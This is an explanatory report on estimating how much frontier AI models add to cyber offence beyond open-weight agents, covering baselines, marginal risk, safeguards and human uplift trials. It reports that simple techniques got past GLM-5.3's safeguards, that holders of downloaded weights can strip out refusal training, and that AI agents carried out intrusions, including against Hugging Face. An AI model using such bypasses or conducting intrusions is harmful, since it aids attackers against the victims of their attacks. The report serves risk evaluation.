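# Measuring how much frontier AI models add to cyber offence beyond open-weight agents

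## Uplift, open-weight models and agent scaffolds

Cyber uplift evaluations estimate how much better an attacker would do with a particular AI model than without it. AI developers and government institutes run them because the strongest models can now find weaknesses in software and build working attacks on them with little human help. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and under what controls. Uplift is difficult to estimate in 2026 because attackers can now download models with some of the same skill for free. A developer with a new model that is good at hacking therefore has to ask what releasing it would change, given the models already available.

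In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. In September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that comparable models had arrived. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had put online for anyone to download, could also build complete exploits on its own. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives Anthropic's counts as 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in how people read those numbers, but they show that how much frontier models add beyond open-weight ones is now a practical question.

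### Frontier models, open weights, uplift and risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, as Claude Mythos Preview was in April 2026. It consists largely of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. Frontier developers currently keep their weights private, and customers use the models through a website, an app or a programming interface. In October 2026, the eight highest-ranked models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed in this sense, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

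An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. For example, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and a hospital or a criminal group can copy it to its own machines and alter it there. Journalists often call these models "open-source", though the developer may keep the training data and code private.

Uplift is how much access to a given model improves an actor's results. Suppose a student with some programming experience breaks into two of ten practice systems in a week with a free model, and five in a week with a new one. The new model's uplift for that student is three systems. The week with the free model is the baseline, meaning the situation without the model under study. An expert who breaks into nine of the ten with either model gets no uplift, so an uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose results it describes.

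Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline, while absolute risk is the total risk from all sources once the model is available. Suppose attackers with free models would carry out 100 damaging intrusions in a country next year, and 104 if a developer also released its new model. The marginal risk of the release is four intrusions and the absolute risk is 104. If another company first published a better free model that by itself raised the number to 103, the marginal risk of the developer's model would fall to one. The developer could then truthfully say that its release adds very little, even though the absolute risk would still be 104.

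Anthropic's counts also depend on the baseline. Mythos Preview adds 56 exploits for somebody who could build none of them alone, but six for somebody who already runs GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview did not change between April and September, but the best free alternative did, so the choice of baseline can determine the result before any testing starts. These differences do not directly measure uplift, because Anthropic counted what the models did alone and uplift concerns what people achieve with them. A public version of Mythos Preview would also come with safeguards (measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access), while a downloaded GLM-5.3 need not have any.

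### What an agent does

A language model takes in text and outputs text, so it needs other software to open a file or contact a server. This software is called a scaffold, though some authors call it a "harness". The scaffold gives the model an objective and a description of the available tools, such as a command line. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result, including any error message, to the model's next input. The model then outputs another request based on that result. For instance, an agent repairing a faulty program runs the program's tests, receives the error, edits a line and runs the tests again. The loop continues until the agent reaches the objective or exhausts its budget, which evaluators usually count in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. An open-weight agent is an open-weight model inside such a loop.

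An agent's usefulness depends largely on how well it keeps this loop going. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared two open-weight models on a suite of attack challenges. GLM-5.2 often completed the early reconnaissance, or even a first stage of exploitation, but solved none of the challenges. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got further. It kept track of the state of the attack, interpreted tool output correctly and recovered after failed approaches, but it produced no verified solution on a harder set of challenges. Irregular's evaluators attributed the improvement partly to reliability over long tasks, as well as to technical skill.

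An evaluator therefore tests a whole system, and the score reflects the model, scaffold, instructions and budget together. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that its scores on a common software-repair benchmark tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, and names the instructions, scaffold and token budget as the likely reasons. On mathematics benchmarks, using the answer instructions that Z.ai recommends made a difference of 5 to 10 per cent. These benchmarks don't test security, but nothing suggests that hacking scores are less sensitive to such choices, and a weak scaffold could make an open-weight model look less dangerous than it would be with a better one.

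Safeguards are also part of the system. CAISI measured the hacking ability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off, to see the most the models could do. A member of the public who signs up for GPT-5.5 gets it with those safeguards on. The scores therefore measure the models' capability, and the uplift to an ordinary customer may be much smaller.

### From a weakness to an intrusion

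Evaluators also divide an attack into stages. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, such as a line of code that mishandles memory. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack, that is, an input that crashes the program or, more seriously, makes it run the attacker's code. An exploit may get an intruder into a single machine. Carrying an operation through a network means moving from that machine to others, gathering passwords and access rights, until the intruder reaches the target data or system.

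A model can be far ahead at one stage of cyber offence and ordinary at another. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. It found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on vulnerability discovery is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142 per cent in April and by 262 per cent in May, just after Anthropic gave defenders the model. But Anthropic also gave them up to $100 million in credits to use it, and a similar increase in spending on older models might have produced much the same rise.

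Results from curl, a heavily audited code library, support that suspicion. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on the code before Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that the newer model's advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This complicates estimates of uplift, because the same model might add a great deal to an attacker who has a list of weaknesses but no exploits, and little to one who is still looking for weaknesses.

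Kimi K3 shows a different imbalance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it together in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, whereas the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41. The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network of about 20 machines in which an agent must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

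So a model that could not complete a single browser exploit took over a small corporate network. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Chrome's engine is real software, whereas the range has a path that its builders deliberately included, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. A browser exploit probably depends on getting one very hard thing exactly right, while the range rewards carrying out a long series of more ordinary steps without losing track. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended enterprise systems to which the agent already has initial access.

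GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that it matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on short, narrow tasks, but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI warns against reading too much into this. It has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and when an agent stalls partway through a network, it is unclear from the record whether the agent lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters because a human attacker can take over the planning, but may have no way to get an exploit that neither the attacker nor the agent can build.

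### What changes when the weights are public

A developer that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, block suspicious requests, close accounts, fix safeguards that people have bypassed and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. It can do none of this for a copy running on somebody else's machine, and it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded and passed on. The safeguard that remains in the weights is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI therefore describes the open release of a highly cyber-capable model as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

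Refusals are inconsistent even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. It never refused on ten exploit-building tasks without such a purpose, probably because security researchers and criminals ask for much the same work and the request alone rarely shows which of them is asking. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. That comparison matters much less for an attacker who is prepared to modify the weights than for people who use GLM-5.3 unmodified, because modifying a self-hosted model can defeat its safeguards however well they resist clever wording.

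Because release is irreversible, a capable model that becomes public stays in the baseline of every later evaluation, so that baseline can rise but not fall. A closed developer that holds back a stronger model gives defenders some time, which AISI put at four to seven months in mid-2026 and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, at six to seven. Holding the model back can do no more than that if someone else publishes an equally capable one.

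Open weights have considerable benefits, and AISI, which spends much of its time on the risks, lists several. An organisation can run the model privately without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and rely on a version that no provider will alter or retire. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, cited by Newsroom America, thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents a mass concentration of power.

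Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but about seventy runs with it would cost the same as one with Opus. Low prices help both small companies checking their own software and attackers who don't mind failing often.

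Defenders already use open-weight models. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, the platform from which many people download open weights, the company fended off the attack with the help of open-weight models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whose argument Blanco summarises, pointed out on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. He argued that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but it is weak evidence of safety because nobody can monitor the downloaded copies and victims seldom learn which model an intruder used.

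### The models from April to November 2026

Six models come up repeatedly below. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also closed, followed that month, and the two produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged it probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July and later published its weights under a licence that permits use, modification and distribution, as TechInformed reports. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back for two weeks of safety and security work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a closed model for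 finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November. OpenAI at first limited access to a small number of approved customers because it was concerned that attackers could use the model to make attacks much more powerful, as Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

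## Which baseline to compare against

Uplift is the difference between two results, so its size depends on which result the evaluator subtracts. In an invented example, attackers with some training attempt the same intrusion many times. They succeed 5 per cent of the time without AI, 30 per cent with the best open-weight agent, 45 per cent with a new frontier model whose safeguards are off, and 20 per cent with the public version of that model, whose safeguards are on.

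With safeguards off, the frontier model's uplift is +40 percentage points over no AI and +15 over the open-weight agent. As deployed, its uplift is +15 over no AI (20 minus 5) and -10 over the open-weight agent. A critic could correctly say that the model makes attackers nine times as successful, while its developer could correctly say that a free download would serve them better. An uplift of "15 points" could describe either the model without safeguards compared with the open-weight agent or the deployed model compared with no AI. Points are still better than ratios. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would add far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

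Attackers would still have the open-weight agent after the new model's release, so the negative figure does not mean that the release would hinder them. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects attackers to keep using open-weight models, because developers of closed models have teams that watch for attackers and block them. The new model's uplift is zero for an attacker who ignores it, and could be positive for one who uses both models if each is good at something the other is not.

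The 20 per cent also depends on the safeguards holding. An attacker who got past them would move towards 45 per cent, so we need both the capability score and the deployed score. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish both, and observes that companies and outside evaluators often test a model only with its safeguards or only without them.

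### Six baselines in use

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | How much could the model help somebody who has no AI at all? |
| Web search only | Does the model offer more than a determined person could look up? |
| The developer's previous model | What did the latest round of development change? |
| The best open-weight agent | What does the model add for an attacker who can already download one? |
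| A competitor's closed model | Could attackers get the same help from another company's product? |
| Unaided human performance | Can the model do work that used to need a skilled person? |

Risk modellers tend to use a baseline of no AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without language models, estimates it from past incidents, historical frequencies and expert review, and then estimates how much language models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. RAND, an American research organisation, likewise gave the control group in its trial no AI. This baseline has the advantage of staying fixed, but it attributes to a new model everything that older models already made possible, and by late 2026 an attacker with no access to AI is rather unrealistic.

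Web search made sense as a baseline when models mostly answered questions, but a search engine can't run a tool or recover from an error, so almost any working agent would look impressive beside it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that tests for dangerous uses typically compare a model's answers, openly or implicitly, with internet search results. It suggests other available models as a better baseline for judging what a particular release adds.

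A loosely worded baseline can change unnoticed as new tools are released. Amazon's safety framework, first published in February 2025, covers uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The framework gives internet search as an example of an existing tool. GLM-5.3 is also a publicly available tool, so the same wording now arguably sets a much higher bar.

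Comparing a model with its developer's previous one shows progress most clearly. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The network had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, and no deliberately planted way in. This is a large jump, but it does not show how far an open-weight agent would have got on the same range. AISI also tested the models with their safeguards off.

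A competitor's closed model is a less reliable baseline than an open-weight one, though several companies' safety rules refer to it, because the competitor can tighten the model's safeguards or withdraw it at any time. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) adds that outsiders often lack the information to judge the rival model's capabilities or safeguards.

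Comparing a model with humans measures what the model can do alone rather than its uplift. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators must collect and report human baselines more rigorously before comparisons with AI mean much.

The best open-weight agent is the most important baseline for deciding what a frontier model adds in 2026. OpenAI used a version of this baseline in 2025 to assess its own open-weight release, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) judged the marginal risk small, partly because of how gpt-oss compared with existing open-weight models. It also reported that the comparison varied across evaluations, and that it compared the models only on scores, although one might be easier to adapt or less prone to invent facts.

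But not every attacker could use the best open-weight agent instead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Z.ai and the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, though a skilled team can pass a modified version on to people who could not have made it. Williams and colleagues note that an attacker may not know which model is most useful, and that moving from a closed product to an open model can be costly. In the invented example, a lone beginner's real baseline might therefore be anywhere between 5 and 30 per cent, which would make the frontier model's uplift for that person larger than 15 points.

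### The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

Much of the current discussion of baselines goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They examined how much risk open-weight models add beyond that from closed models and older technology. They proposed six steps for assessing each kind of misuse and applied them to tools that find software vulnerabilities automatically.

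1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to state-sponsored groups.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had free tools for finding weaknesses, and they need only one weakness, whereas defenders must deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything, scan their own software first, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
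4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these ran on open models. Closed models were easier to monitor, though looking for vulnerabilities is often legitimate, so monitoring would not reliably catch misuse.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Language models were already helping defenders to test software more widely and to explain malicious code, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
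6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk from open models in automated vulnerability detection was low at the time. This conclusion did not cover malware, which they said needed a separate analysis. They also did not judge whether any model should be released, because the framework has no step for weighing benefits against risks. They assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, meaning that those studies could not establish an increase in risk by themselves, even if their claims were true.

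The answer to step 4 has since changed. Anthropic got 50 working exploits from GLM-5.3, which shows that an open-weight model can now build attacks on weaknesses as well as find them. Evidence of malicious use is weaker. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, cites an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in late 2025, that AI conducted almost entirely by itself, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. These cases make AI-run attacks hard to dismiss, but Booz Allen's account does not attribute any of them to an open-weight model.

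The assumptions in step 6 have also become less certain. The defenders' head start with Mythos Preview shrank once GLM-5.3 was released. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his position on 30 October after "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures. He saw the wave as a sign that AI's cyber risks were starting to materialise, but took reports of overstretched incident responders as evidence that the system was working. Saxe is more confident in the defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Disclosures are consistent with either view, because they let defenders fix a vulnerability but also let attackers exploit it in systems that haven't been fixed.

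The steps remain useful even though the open model was the new technology in 2024 and is now part of the baseline. An evaluator applying them to a frontier model today would count open-weight agents, along with any defences organisations have built against them, as part of the existing risk in step 2.

### Why an estimate needs a date

Each stronger open-weight release raises the baseline. An evaluator who compared a frontier model with GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would have had to reconsider that choice in July, when UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3, and again at the end of August, when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. The baseline can also rise between releases, because people keep improving the scaffolds around old models and training the models further. An uplift figure therefore needs a date as well as the name of the open-weight model and its scaffold.

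To continue the invented example, suppose a new open-weight agent raises the attackers' success rate from 30 to 42 per cent. With safeguards off, the frontier model's uplift over the best open-weight agent falls from 15 points to 3, while its uplift over no AI is still 40.

The answer depends on a forecast of when a stronger open-weight agent will arrive, because a developer deciding on a release cares about the months after it as well as the launch day. If that agent arrived after six months, roughly the gap that Barry measured, the frontier model's average uplift over its first year would be 9 points. The average would be 6 points if the agent arrived after three months, and would stay at 15 if it never arrived.

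Including unreleased models in the baseline is risky, however. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so. One company's forecast could then help bring about the releases it predicts. Reporting the uplift on the day of testing separately from any forecast would at least let others check the forecast later.

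### Marginal and absolute risk

Evaluators could instead estimate the total risk and ask whether it is acceptable, without subtracting a baseline. Some industries do this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aviation has long records of component failures from which to calculate such rates, but AI developers have little comparable history. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledged in 2025 that numerical estimates of extreme AI risks often rest on expert opinion.

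Differences in risk are easier to measure than total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to estimate their total probability well, but that a comparison can be informative even when the totals are uncertain. An evaluator can give two agents the same tasks and count the successes without knowing how often anyone will attack a power grid. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* similarly recommends using its estimates to rank risks and judge their direction. European transport regulation also offers a precedent, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones.

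A small difference from the baseline does not show whether the total risk is acceptable. Suppose developers regard an uplift of up to 3 points as negligible, and five successive models each add 3 points. Every release passes, yet the attackers' success rate rises from 30 to 45 per cent, which would have caused alarm had it come from one model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Tse and colleagues advise open-weight developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. OpenAI's gpt-oss study, which relied on a marginal comparison, also recommended watching absolute risk for this reason.

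Some critics reject the whole approach. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and compares AI developers to a careless laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The comparison works better for accidents than for cyber misuse. A second careless laboratory would add its own 1 per cent chance, so its marginal risk is as large as the first one's. But an attacker may need only one capable model, so a second of equal ability could add very little, provided that attackers know about the first and can readily use it. The critics' objection is stronger when those conditions don't hold, or when a series of small improvements has made the existing risk intolerable.

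A fixed baseline helps prevent gradual increases in risk from going unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. It recommends that they state which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones continue, and that it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI.

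Those objections apply to basing decisions on a fixed baseline alone, and an evaluator can report both figures with little extra work. In the invented example, +40 would be the rise in attackers' success rate since they had no AI, and +15 would be the part of that rise that the new model adds to what they could already download. Whether a 45 per cent success rate is tolerable would still depend on how many people attempt such intrusions and how much damage each success does.

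## Randomised trials with human participants

The success rates in the invented example could in principle come from a randomised controlled trial. As in a drug trial, researchers give a model to some people and withhold it from others, then compare what the two groups achieve. Unlike a benchmark, a trial includes the people who use the model, so it comes closest to measuring uplift directly. But trials are slow and need many participants, and researchers have published very few on hacking. RAND's trial with 157 people is the most substantial so far, but its comparison group had no AI, so it doesn't show how much a frontier model adds beyond an open-weight agent.

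### How a trial works

Researchers first recruit people and measure their skill, since uplift depends on it. They then randomly assign each person to a group, called an arm. If participants chose their own arm, the more motivated ones might pick the AI and do better because of their motivation. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but a small trial can still end up with the stronger people in one arm by chance. To reduce that risk, researchers can first sort participants by skill or experience with AI, then randomly assign the people at each level to the arms.

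Every arm gets the same tasks and the same time limit. The AI arm also gets the model, while the control arm gets the baseline the researchers chose, such as web search. The researchers then compare how many people in each arm finish the tasks and how long they take.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of such a trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on biology tasks, 77 of them with frontier models and web search and 76, the control group, with web search only. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance so that they could not later pick whichever result looked best. The people who judged the work did not know who had used AI. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly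 assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI services on the control group's laptops and network. Four of the 76 controls still reported occasional AI use, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

Cheating by control participants is a bigger problem in these trials than in medicine. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running trials of language models. One pointed out that patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug themselves, whereas a control participant with internet access can easily open a chatbot. If controls secretly use AI, the gap between the arms shrinks and the trial understates the uplift. Participants also know whether they have AI, since there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, and some of those who have it may try harder because they expect it to help.

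Randomising does not remove these problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, psychology and other fields, warns that cheating by controls or a model update partway through can undermine a randomised trial's causal conclusion. It recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was designing a cyber trial when a public model began refusing many more requests, though its name had not changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

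### The RAND trial for the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 28 May 2026) reports the results. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half with access to AI tools and half without. The models were all closed and among the strongest of 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

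The participants were either novices or "technical" people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that followed an attack from start to finish. The chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the steps themselves. They had eight hours for the harder challenges.

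On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The differences in speed and most of the differences in whole-chain completion were statistically insignificant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced differences that large.

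Another weakness of the speed ratios is that they cover only the people who finished. Random assignment made the two arms comparable at the start, but the finishers in each arm may not have been comparable. AI may have helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up. If those novices were slow, the ratio understates how much time AI saved everyone else.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue, and distinguish it from "execution" uplift, which would help at every step. The difference matters for estimating risk. A beginner who has learned the basics from a model may need it less next time, and may go on to harder attacks with other tools. But a model that only gets people started will not produce many successful attackers if they still fail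 at the later steps. A trial that ends after a day or so is too short to show which of these happens. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and to keep fixing known vulnerabilities.

In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI access had a request refused, and 40 per cent of those (about a fifth of the AI arm) needed three or more follow-ups. RAND therefore measured something close to the uplift from models as deployed, with at least some safeguards on. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues used models without their safety classifiers, so it was closer to a test of capability. An attacker who downloads a model and removes its refusals would not lose time to them, so an open-weight arm might have had an advantage over RAND's AI arm even with a somewhat weaker model.

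### Why an 18-point difference can be insignificant

An uplift of 18 points sounds large, but a trial of this size can easily produce it by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 40 novices in each arm, roughly what we would get by splitting 157 people evenly between two arms and two skill levels. Suppose also that about 40 per cent of them completed the chain. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the arms would typically vary from one repetition of the trial to the next, is then:

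√(0.4 × 0.6 / 40 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 40) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here roughly 22 points. The interval around an estimate of 18 points would therefore run from about −4 to +40. It includes zero, so the result would not be statistically significant, but that would not show there was no uplift, because the interval also includes an alarming uplift of 40 points.

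The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is even weaker. The estimated gains were 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but both figures are uncertain and their errors combine in the 13-point difference. With 40 people in each of the four groups, the interval around that difference would be about 31 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence for a larger uplift among novices as limited, although the pattern fits other studies in which AI narrowed gaps in skill.

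More participants would narrow these intervals, but the number needed rises quickly as the uplift to be detected gets smaller. Under the same assumptions, a trial would need about 115 people per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true uplift of 18 points at the usual significance threshold, and about 1,500 per arm to detect 5 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a threshold ten times stricter for new causal claims, which would raise the 115 to nearly 200. Few trials are this large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total, and only three had more than 1,000.

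Difficult tasks cause a different problem, known as a floor effect, in which hardly anyone in either arm finishes, even if the model helps. This happened with RAND's harder chains and in the biology trial, where 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it completed the main sequence of tasks. Such a result shows that the model doesn't make the whole job easy, but not whether it is useless or helps people complete most of the steps.

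Researchers can recover some of this information by counting intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues did this, the AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller cyber study by Che, Poveda and colleagues, also counted steps. It gave some novices code written by language models and others only the internet. The 38 participants made 101 attempts at eight simple offensive tasks, and those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (interval 0.16 to 1.71). This is one of the few statistically significant results in the field. A task-by-task comparison found an effect in the same direction, but it was not significant, probably because there were only eight tasks. Weaker participants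 gained the most, though some of that could be chance, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time with or without help.

Counting completed steps makes a trial more sensitive, but it measures progress through an attack, and a participant who gets one step further has not necessarily broken into anything. The result is most relevant to attackers with plenty of time, because someone who is stuck at step six after eight hours may finish within a week.

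### Earlier experiments

The first trials of AI-assisted hacking used much weaker models than today's. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) reports a June 2023 experiment in which people with varying hacking experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines.

Meta ran a larger study before it released Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model, in July 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama as a chatbot. With the model, novices completed 22 per cent more phases of the attack and experts completed 6 per cent fewer. Neither difference was significant, and no novice completed every phase in either hour.

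Everyone took the challenge without AI first, so the novices may have improved in the second hour because of what they had learned in the first. Other confounding factors worked in the opposite direction, as some sessions overran into people's meetings and some participants didn't like to interrupt the model during a long answer. Wan and colleagues acknowledge these problems and conclude that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent. If they had chosen at random which participants used the model first, they could have separated its effect from that of practice.

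### When people do worse than the model alone

A poor result in a trial with human participants may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the participants did not know how to elicit it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second explanation can be important. It compared novices with and without access to several frontier models, and also ran models alone on the same questions. The novices with AI did far better than those without it, but often worse than the models alone. On one benchmark they scored 0.25 and the best model scored 0.49. There were exceptions, including a set of very difficult exam questions on which the novices scored 0.28 and the best model 0.21.

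The researchers suggest that participants sometimes relied too little on models that knew more than they did. Cyber trials should therefore also give the tasks to the model alone. If both the model and the people using it fail, the model probably can't do the task. If only the people fail, better training or a better scaffold might remove the obstacle, so the low uplift may not last.

RAND later ran a similar check with newer models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it little guidance and no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened mainly when a process had stalled. Almost everyone in the trial had failed these challenges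 a few months earlier, including technical people who had a chatbot and eight hours to work.

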